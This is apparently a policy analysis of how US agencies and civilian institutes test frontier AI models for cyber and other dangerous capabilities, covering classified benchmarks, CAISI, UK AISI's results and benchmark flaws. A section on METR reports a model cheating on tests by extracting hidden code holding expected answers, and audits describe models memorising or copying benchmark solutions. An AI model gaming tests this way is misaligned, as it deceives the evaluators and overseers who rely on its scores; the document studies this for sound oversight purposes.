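There is a very strong case for temporarily keeping an unpatched software flaw secret, but the details still have to reach the software's maker, and the patch has to reach everyone who runs the software. The cyber defence provisions of EO 14409 reflect this by setting up a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes and directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. A finding that stays inside the NSA gives the agency early knowledge but does not protect these organisations.

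A case from December 2026 shows how a government can warn people without publishing the details. AI companies had disclosed discoveries that might weaken encryption, which keeps messages and stored data private. Anthropic said it had found a method that quantum computers could use even against encryption designed to resist them. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" and told agencies with national security systems to upgrade, and to isolate and monitor anything they could not fix immediately. The NSA and two other government bodies also said in a joint statement that recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption.

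Early knowledge was clearly useful here. It came from the companies' own disclosures, and the NSA's response included a public warning. The episode supports fast reporting to a security agency but gives little support to keeping the agency's general conclusions secret.

### Models used only inside companies

If early knowledge of a model is valuable, that is an argument for obtaining it before the developer prepares the model for release. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* makes this argument about "undisclosed models", which only a company's own staff can use. It estimates that, in early 2026, these were about two months ahead of the best models known to the public. Some staff use them to write software and do AI research while others make them cheaper to run and train them to refuse harmful requests.

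The order counts its 30 days back from a planned release to trusted partners, so it sets no date for a model that never leaves the company. The order also lets developers ask about models "under development", but the think tank points out that this may not involve any access or testing. A company could therefore have a model with exceptional hacking ability without the government knowing. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, have never released a model.

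The think tank gives two main reasons why this matters for security. A foreign state could steal an internal model and obtain a better hacking tool than American defenders have, and an employee could misuse one. It proposes three remedies:

- The agencies could read the existing voluntary framework as covering a model as soon as it matches or exceeds the best otherwise available within the company.
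- The president could require leading companies to submit such models to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies.
- Companies could report regularly on their best internal models, including benchmark scores, the computing power devoted to them and known security weaknesses.

At meetings on 4 August, by contrast, White House officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Testers can learn more about what customers will receive from a nearly finished model, but the company's staff will have used it for longer before the government sees it. In October, Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, came closer to the think tank's position. He told an interviewer that he wanted a dialogue in which "each step we make, the government is informed", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop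 on the Beat’*. However, the requirement he was considering, that companies report incidents, would give the government much less than access to every internal model.

The gap in the order does not mean that the NSA should hold a copy of each model. A copy on a government computer would not stop a thief from stealing the company's copy, and it would create a second target. A self-hosted model with its safeguards off is "exactly what an insider would reach for", according to the commentary in War on the Rocks, and that applies to government insiders too. The August framework is meant to limit this risk by requiring high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses a model, Axios reported.

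If the companies reported honestly, officials could learn much of what they don't know from regular reports, without moving the model. They could ask for access when a report worried them. The reports could also go to more than one body, and the think tank's own list of recipients includes CAISI. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* makes a similar case about the danger of internal models but objects that outside auditors cannot see them either. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. People who want someone outside the company to examine these models can still disagree about whether it should be the NSA.

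### How long secrecy stays useful

A finding about a closed model's hacking ability is most sensitive while attackers have no comparable model. It becomes less sensitive when a similar open-weight model appears, because anyone can download that model, remove its safeguards and run it without supervision.

UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The new estimate is based on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack without help. The main network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

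| Open-weight model | On the short tasks | On The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, about 4 months older | Similar to Opus 4.5, a little under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5, about 5 months older | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, about 7 months older |

The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at cyber tasks. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

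The estimate gives a rough idea of how long a finding stays sensitive. Suppose the NSA begins testing a closed model 30 days before its release on 1 January 2027. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model of similar cyber ability would appear between May and August. A finding that the closed model could carry out a certain kind of attack would therefore stay sensitive for about 5 to 8 months from the start of testing, or 6 to 9 months if the NSA had received the model two months before release. After that, attackers could get the capability from the open-weight model, and keeping the finding secret would still prevent defenders from being warned. This favours having the agency set a date for reviewing the classification at the time it makes the finding.

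By then, the finding would also describe models that were no longer at the frontier. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports UK AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the best models could complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long after 4 to 7 months.

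The calculation could easily be wrong for the most capable models. UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight developers would match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. Its later test of Kimi K3 with CAISI gives some reason to doubt that they will. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and set a new record for open-weight models but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. A finding about a model like Mythos may therefore stay sensitive for longer than 7 months.

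Someone has to keep measuring the gap to know when secrecy has stopped being useful, but the August framework does not cover open-weight models. The White House told developers about this exclusion on the same day that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was promoting worldwide use of American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The agencies running the classified process will need outside evidence, such as the work of CAISI and UK AISI, to judge when their own findings no longer need protection.

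UK AISI also cautioned that its results cover only cyber capabilities. They cannot show how soon an open-weight model will match a closed one in helping someone make a biological weapon. A hazardous answer in a biology test would remain hazardous even after open-weight models caught up, because the instructions would still work.

How long details of a software flaw need to stay secret depends instead on how quickly people install patches. Secrecy may stop being useful sooner if an open-weight model catches up, because more people can then find the same flaw themselves. Encryption is harder still, since a patch protects only new data. The NSA warned in December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they have the means. A detailed method for breaking an old form of encryption could therefore stay dangerous for as long as the stolen files remain sensitive.

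Test materials also stay useful for longer than the 4-to-7-month estimate suggests. A secret test still works after an equally capable open-weight model appears, and testers will want to run the same questions on that model to show that it has caught up. A test becomes less useful when its questions leak or the best models solve them all. Even then, a question based on a classified hacking technique may need protection for as long as the technique works.

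## The case for a civilian body that publishes

Most people who want a civilian institute to control evaluation data accept that some tests need classified knowledge. They want CAISI, or a similar body, to hold the data, publish what it safely can, and call on the NSA for specialist tests. They argue that people outside government need a shared account of what the models can do, and that developers cooperate more readily with testers who neither spy nor regulate.

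### Who needs a public account

Because the process is classified, customers choosing an AI model will not know which tests the government ran, what counted as a pass or how one model compared with another, as Campus Technology pointed out in August. Smaller developers and researchers cannot check whether officials treat every company alike.

Five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) made a broader complaint in a letter of 3 August. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly described how the Commerce Department had restricted two Anthropic models. On 12 June, the department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security concern without saying what it was. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted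 the last restrictions 18 days later. According to later accounts, the concern was a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards.

The senators argued that cloud providers, infrastructure operators and allied countries will avoid relying on American models if they can lose access without notice, and that some will choose Chinese models instead. Their only evidence of a switch is that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, which is weak evidence because a share price reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' choices. Their concern about losing access without notice is more convincing, because a hospital that builds a model into its software needs some idea of what could make the government withdraw it.

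A public finding would have helped these customers only partly. The department could not safely have published a working jailbreak, but it could have described the kind of harm the jailbreak allowed and what Anthropic had to fix. Customers could then have judged how long the suspension might last. They would still have lost access to the models, so some of the senators' complaint is about the government's power to suspend a model rather than secrecy.

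### What members of Congress asked for

The first request came from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, in a letter of 26 June to Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Budd asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He praised the NSA's cyber security expertise and did not ask for CAISI to take over the classified benchmark.

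Budd argued for publishing because researchers can build on open findings and businesses can avoid unsafe products by using CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He asked for publication only "to the extent possible", so officials who think nearly everything is sensitive could comply while publishing almost nothing.

The five Democrats asked nine questions, several of which concern evaluation. They wanted to know:

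- the public standards for deciding that a model is a national security risk
- the roles of CAISI, the NSA and other agencies
- whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and under what legal authority
- how a company could submit technical evidence or appeal

They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and said a lasting process would need a law. They did not say who should hold the test records, so their letter supports a public account of the rules more clearly than it supports having a civilian body hold them.

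Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August for the Democratic minority on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked why CAISI's directors had changed, and why its testing agreements had been removed from the web and its model assessments halted. He also asked how the department would measure the risks of Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director, and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. He asked for answers by 1 September.

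Khanna was especially concerned that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". The case for publishing these results is unusually strong, because a report that a Chinese model repeats party talking points gives an attacker nothing to use and helps a school or newspaper decide whether to use the model.

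His letter also draws on the joint assessment of Kimi K3 that CAISI and UK AISI published in July. So CAISI was still able to publish a finding about a Chinese model's hacking ability, which is arguably more sensitive than one about its politics.

The administration does not seem to have published a reply to any of the three letters. In November the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI from the Associated Press, and instead sent a statement about the Super Intelligence Force and American leadership. Kratsios came closest to answering when he told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026), but that remark addressed its budget and not its freedom to publish.

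### OpenAI's plan and the claim about cooperation

The most detailed plan for a civilian lead is OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which appeared on the day Trump signed EO 14409. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and fund it properly. Security and scientific agencies would immediately lend it staff and data on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and it would have access to classified computers for testing. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

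This arrangement would suit OpenAI, because developers would keep the final decision on releases and the federal law would override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI would also have developers disclose CAISI's findings and explain how they responded. A company summarising its own results has a reason to pick the flattering ones, so readers would be better served if CAISI could publish its own summary.

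OpenAI wanted CAISI to run the evaluations but did not make its cooperation conditional on this. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) cites a Politico interview in which Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, said the company was pleased with the order but would try to persuade Trump to hand evaluation to CAISI. Lehane cited CAISI's "sophisticated testing" and the close relationship it had built with OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the order "gets the balance right".

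Other evidence that developers prefer a civilian tester is mixed. Developers have worked voluntarily with CAISI and its predecessor since 2024, which shows that a body without legal powers can obtain unreleased models. But the NSA's role did not stop three of the largest companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, from reviewing a draft of the new framework in late July and sending in edits, according to Fortune (2026), which cited Politico. Editing a draft is a much smaller commitment than handing over a model, so this does not show whether they would hand one over. Civilian testers do not always get models before release either, since Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI.

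It is also only partly true that CAISI does not regulate, because although it has no power over developers, it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive against Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July analysis, reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials and others with access to the president. Even so, a developer could reasonably worry that what it shows CAISI will reach the officials who control exports.

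### What UK AISI published about Mythos

Britain has gone furthest in publishing some results and withholding the rest. Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, so most people could not try it. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave them an outside account of the model.

UK AISI ran two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" tasks, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The harder test was The Last Ones, the simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

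UK AISI explained that its results were limited because the network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had been given network access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that includes operational technology, the systems that control physical machinery. UK AISI warned against taking much comfort from this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems and was never properly tested on the industrial ones. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* supported this warning, reporting that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones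 in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement on The Last Ones precisely, but the first completion of Cooling Tower is a clear change.

UK AISI was just as open in the May report about problems with the tests. Mythos Preview had completed all six of the longest short-suite tasks on every attempt, so those tasks could no longer measure how capable it was. UK AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the suite's tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also reported that leaving out any one model changed its estimate of the doubling time in the earlier trend from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

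A reader of the two reports learns that a model can carry out the whole attack, roughly how reliably and under what conditions. Both reports omit the run records, the task answers and the commands the model used to get through the networks, so outsiders cannot use the reports to repeat the attack or to check UK AISI's scoring.

Several groups used the results. UK AISI says it tracks AI models' progress at cyber tasks to help governments prepare, and it works with the NCSC, which publishes advice for businesses. The April report referred organisations to the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme and recommended regular updates, strong access controls and thorough logging. By May, the NCSC had also published advice on using AI models to find software flaws. The law firm Stephenson Harwood relied on the April results in a briefing, *That Mythos moment*, which explained that UK AISI could compare Mythos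 with older models because it had run the same kinds of cyber tests since 2023.

None of this shows that any company installed a patch because of the reports, and the NCSC might have issued its advice anyway. The law firm is better evidence for publishing, because a private firm needed a public finding to advise its clients, while the NCSC could have received a classified one.

### Unpublished tests with public scores

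NIST has started a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), that keeps test data private and publishes the scores. It set out the plan on 24 July (NIST, 2026). An organisation gives NIST an original dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs each model on data the developer has never seen, then lists the model's name, the task, the score and a measure of uncertainty on a public leaderboard.

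This deals with the problem of leaked test questions without hiding the results. Dataset owners learn how leading models perform on their own material, and developers can compare their models with rivals' models on the same terms. NIST's *FAQs* add that NIST will protect both the data and the models as "controlled unclassified information", a US category for material that is not secret but requires careful handling.

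AITE does not yet show that the method would work for dangerous capabilities. It began with three tests and results from one model. In the tests, models analyse images related to quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, and a good score on any of them would not alarm a security agency. The programme is run by a part of NIST other than CAISI. Its plans cover only unclassified data, so a test built on the NSA's secret techniques would have to be run elsewhere.

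A cyber leaderboard would need more care. NIST could publish broad results, as UK AISI does, and keep scores for individual attack skills private. Each score would also need a plain description of what the test covered, because a buyer could assume that the score applies more widely. NIST warns AITE's users that scores on its small set of tasks may not carry over to new data.

### How independent is CAISI?

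A civilian body can publish a trustworthy account only if its superiors let it report unwelcome results. CAISI's recent history gives reasons to doubt that it has this freedom. In April, the White House removed its director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Khanna cites reports that the White House ousted both men, but writes elsewhere in the same letter that Fall resigned. CAISI has had no full-time head since, because its acting director also runs NIST.

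CAISI also has little money. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) noted in a funding letter that Congress had given NIST $1.85 billion, of which $10 million, about half of one per cent, was for CAISI. A government technology fund lent CAISI another $10 million over two years, bringing its funding this year to about $15 million.

The Associated Press puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's $10 million, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. The two figures are roughly consistent if Transformer's includes the loan. Estimates of the staffing gap differ more. Transformer says UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, but a supporter of a Senate bill on CAISI, quoted by Senator Todd Young's office, said it had ten times as many.

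Members of both parties want to spend more, though they disagree on how much:

| Source of the figure | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation | $10 million |
| Ceiling in the AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill | $20 million |
| Think tank's estimate for a limited CAISI | $26 million |
| Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate of what it needs | Close to $100 million |

The $26 million estimate, from the US think tank IFP, covers basic evaluations and standards. CAISI would get less than that even if the House bill passed. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports the much higher figure given by Obernolte, a California Republican. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, also said that funding should perhaps be higher than his colleagues had proposed. Hostility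 from the president's party therefore does not fully explain CAISI's small budget.

More money would let CAISI run more of its own tests, but it would not protect the results from political pressure. By about April, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI, according to a Commerce official cited in an October report by The Information, which Reuters summarised. If that is right, the White House had a chance to influence CAISI's management before the executive order, and well before the informal reporting arrangement that the Associated Press described in November.

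That November report relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously. Some critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry, though the article gives no example of an altered finding. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Both could happen, and if CAISI needed White House approval to publish, the extra money would make it more useful to the government but not to the public.

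CAISI's aims also make it awkward for the institute to report a serious fault in an American model. According to a March presentation by NIST (2026), its areas of focus include supporting the adoption of AI across the US economy and shaping international conditions in favour of American AI. The public assessments that Budd praised were of Chinese models. Their findings may well be right, but a buyer in another country would have more reason to trust CAISI if it regularly published comparable results for American models.

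UK AISI isn't fully independent either. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director, Transformer reported. These links may help explain its influence, and they show that a civilian institute can have close ties to a spy agency and still publish critical findings. In their published accounts of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic have listed several weaknesses that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found.

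The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in June, would write CAISI's role into law and order a study of moving it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed putting it in the Energy, War or State Department, because the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth can conflict with safety. Moving CAISI to the Department of War would put a civilian tester in the same department as the NSA. Transformer expects a legal basis to help shield CAISI from political influence, but its account of the bill mentions no duty to publish and no protection for a director the White House wants to remove.

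## The researchers' objection: results that outsiders cannot check

An honest, well-funded tester can still get a result wrong. Researchers usually catch such mistakes by rerunning the test or reading its questions and scoring rules, but they can't do either with a classified benchmark. If the NSA finds that a model crosses its threshold for cyber capability, nobody without clearance can repeat the test, look for broken tasks or see how close the score was to the threshold.

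Hickok (2026) raised this problem in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, two weeks after Trump signed EO 14409. She accepts that classifying the benchmark hinders adversaries, but objects that academics and journalists will not know how officials chose the threshold. She also objects that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the August framework was still unreleased on 13 October.

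A wrong result could also affect a company that never volunteered a model for assessment. Breaking Defense quoted Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, as warning that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". A developer can refuse to hand over an unreleased model, but nothing in the order stops the NSA from assessing the version on sale.

### One agency sets the threshold and applies it

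The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, while no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The agency could wrongly designate a model, which would delay the developer and waste the government's effort. It could also miss a dangerous model, which would reach the public without extra precautions. The memo adds that developers have less reason to volunteer if they cannot tell whether the agency treats their rivals the same way.

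The memo overstates the NSA director's role in saying that the director sets the standards, because the order is ambiguous about who sets the threshold. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, reads the order to mean that the departments set the threshold together and the director designates the models. On that reading, the Treasury and CISA could resist an unreasonable threshold. They would have less power over how the director applied it to a particular model, since the director only has to consult CISA and need not consult the Treasury.

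Combining the two roles is riskier when the threshold is secret. If the NSA wanted to spare a favoured company whose model succeeded in 52% of runs, it could raise the threshold to 55% after the test, and nobody outside the agency would know. There is no evidence that the agency has done anything like this. It could easily rule out the suspicion by giving another body a dated copy of the threshold before testing starts.

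De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, would go further and publish the threshold. For decades, US export rules have listed technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's methods of assessing products stayed classified. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a company knows the key length from its own design but has to test a model to learn how well it hacks. Publishing the threshold would give developers a rough idea of where they stood and make it harder for officials to change it, but would not show whether the test behind it worked.

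### Faults in well-known tests

Outsiders cannot tell how many faults the NSA's benchmark contains, but in 2026 reviewers found many in three of the best-known tests of AI ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describe audits of two programming tests. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had already criticised one of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records the research group's corrections to its own mathematics test.

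| Test | Who could read the tasks | Who found the faults | Share of tasks with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Anyone | OpenAI, which had compiled the test | At least 59.4% of the 138 it audited |
| SWE-bench Pro (public part) | Anyone | The LessWrong author, then OpenAI | About 30% of 731 |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for part of the set | Epoch AI | 42% of 350 |

In both programming tests, a model receives a description of a problem in real software and has to change the code to fix it. Automatic tests that the model cannot see then check whether it has succeeded. OpenAI compiled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from an earlier version. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

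In 2026, OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks in a coding test, choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In one task, the hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so working code could fail. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole test, because OpenAI chose only tasks its model had struggled with, but the 82 faulty tasks are still 16% of the 500. A model that solved every other task would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

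The audit also found that all the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some tasks or their answers from memory. Given only a task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of its description and the official solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. Broken tests were therefore lowering the scores while memorised answers raised them, and nobody could have separated the two effects from the score alone.

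OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published a day later, audited 100 randomly chosen tasks, with analysis by Anthropic's Claude. It found that many of the tests barely checked whether the code did what the task required, and one accepted only a wrong answer. A later commenter on the post had audited the whole set and thought that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, but had reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had also dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the history of the software projects.

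OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July. Its AI-assisted review had found 200 broken tasks and its human reviewers had found 249, which led to the estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI also reported that the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, at least 10 percentage points of that score came from broken ones. The models may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required, or passed tests that were too lenient.

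FrontierMath is the closest of the three to a classified benchmark, because Epoch AI has published only 12 of its 338 current problems. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the test. The test had grown since 2024, so the 5% and 42% error rates are not strictly comparable, but the increase suggests that the first reviewers missed many errors.

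The secrecy around FrontierMath also hid an advantage that OpenAI had. The company paid for much of the test and could see most of the problems it had paid for, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* concedes that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it. Until the disclosure, readers could not take OpenAI's advantage into account. Anyone relying on a classified score would similarly want to know which developers had seen the tasks.

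These cases support independent review more clearly than they support full publication. OpenAI had inside knowledge of SWE-bench Verified and records of its own model's failed attempts, and Epoch AI held the private mathematics problems. SWE-bench Pro is the best example of the benefits of openness, because an outsider found faults in one day that OpenAI took months to confirm. But openness also helped the answers to SWE-bench Verified get into training data, and OpenAI now asks academics and companies to help write tests privately.

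### The same runs, scored three ways

Even a test with sound tasks can give very different results depending on how the testers score it. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. It used more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

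GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
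| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The first would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the last is nearly seven working weeks. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval became so wide.

In a cyber test, it is hard to say which rule on cheating is right. A model that breaks into the scoring system has not done the task, but it has shown the kind of skill that the NSA wants to know about. A security agency could reasonably count the break-in as a success, while a civilian tester could reasonably count it as a failure. If the threshold were 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be a covered model under two of METR's three methods. METR explained all this publicly without publishing its hidden tests, so a security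 agency could probably disclose its own rule on cheating too.

### Three successes in ten runs, or six

Chance also affects the result when a tester runs a model only a few times. On a simulated company network, UK AISI reported that one version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and another in 6 of 10. If the NSA's threshold were success in at least half of the runs, the first version would fall below it and the second would be above it.

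A common way to show the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true success rate in roughly 95% of repeated experiments:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeeded, $n$ is the number of runs, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 3 successes in 10, the formula becomes (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. With 6 successes it becomes (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 31% to 83%.

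The two ranges overlap widely and both include 50%, so ten runs are too few to place either model confidently on one side of the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 50% would score 3 or lower in about 17% of ten-run tests, and 6 or higher in about 38%. An official who saw only "below threshold" or "above threshold" would not know how easily chance could have changed the result.

More runs would narrow the intervals, to about 22–40% for 30 successes in 100 runs and 50–69% for 60 in 100. One long attempt with Opus 4.5 cost UK AISI about $85, so a hundred would have cost about $8,500. A government can afford that, although newer models may cost more to run. But extra runs only reduce the effect of chance, so they would not correct the result if a task is broken or the scoring rule is wrong.

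### Research centres as independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research and development centres do the testing. Universities and non-profits usually run these centres, and a sponsoring government agency funds them. Its memo names four candidates that already do classified work, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on income from AI developers.

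The process would have five steps:

1. The departments named in the order develop the classified benchmark, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Department of War assigns it to a research centre, which receives access directly from the developer.
3. The centre tests the model on isolated computers and keeps the full logs and the versions of the code.
4. The centre sends the government a classified report on its methods and results. For each standard, it says whether the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined".
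5. The director of the NSA decides whether to designate the model.

The "undetermined" category is an improvement because it would let an assessor honestly report 3 or 6 successes in 10 runs. The memo borrows its division of labour from FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors examine a service and a government official decides whether to accept the risk.

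As a starting point for planning, the memo suggests $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million for each year after that, or $110–275 million over five years. The first year would cost at least three times CAISI's $10 million appropriation. The memo says the Department of War and the centres would need to estimate the cost formally, and it suggests a smaller one-year pilot if the money is not available. It also accepts that an extra assessor would take time. That could be awkward within the order's 30-day access period.

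The plan would make the centres independent of the companies but not of the government, because the Department of War, which includes the NSA, would fund them. The staff of a centre that often disagreed with the NSA might worry about its next contract. The Federation of American Scientists' earlier proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, would put a similar centre under the Commerce Department. That would separate it from the NSA, but it would also support export promotion and export controls, so developers might still be wary of it.

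The second weakness is more serious. Under the five steps, the centre tests models against the benchmark, but nobody outside the group that wrote the benchmark has to check it. An assessor who ran SWE-bench Verified perfectly would have reported the wrong number. The government could fix this at little extra cost by asking the centres to audit the tasks and scoring rules before testing the first model, and to report how many they had to repair.

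Outside testers who work for the developers are a cheaper alternative, but their independence is also limited. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI rely entirely on tests by the companies or by testers they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, given the work of CAISI and UK AISI, but METR's arrangement with OpenAI illustrates the problem. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information and that readers should not treat the report as formal oversight.

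### What outside evaluators would need to see

"Access" for outside evaluators can mean anything from typing questions into a chatbot to altering the model. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which combine access to the model with information about it:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
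| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Substantial | Large improvements in capability |
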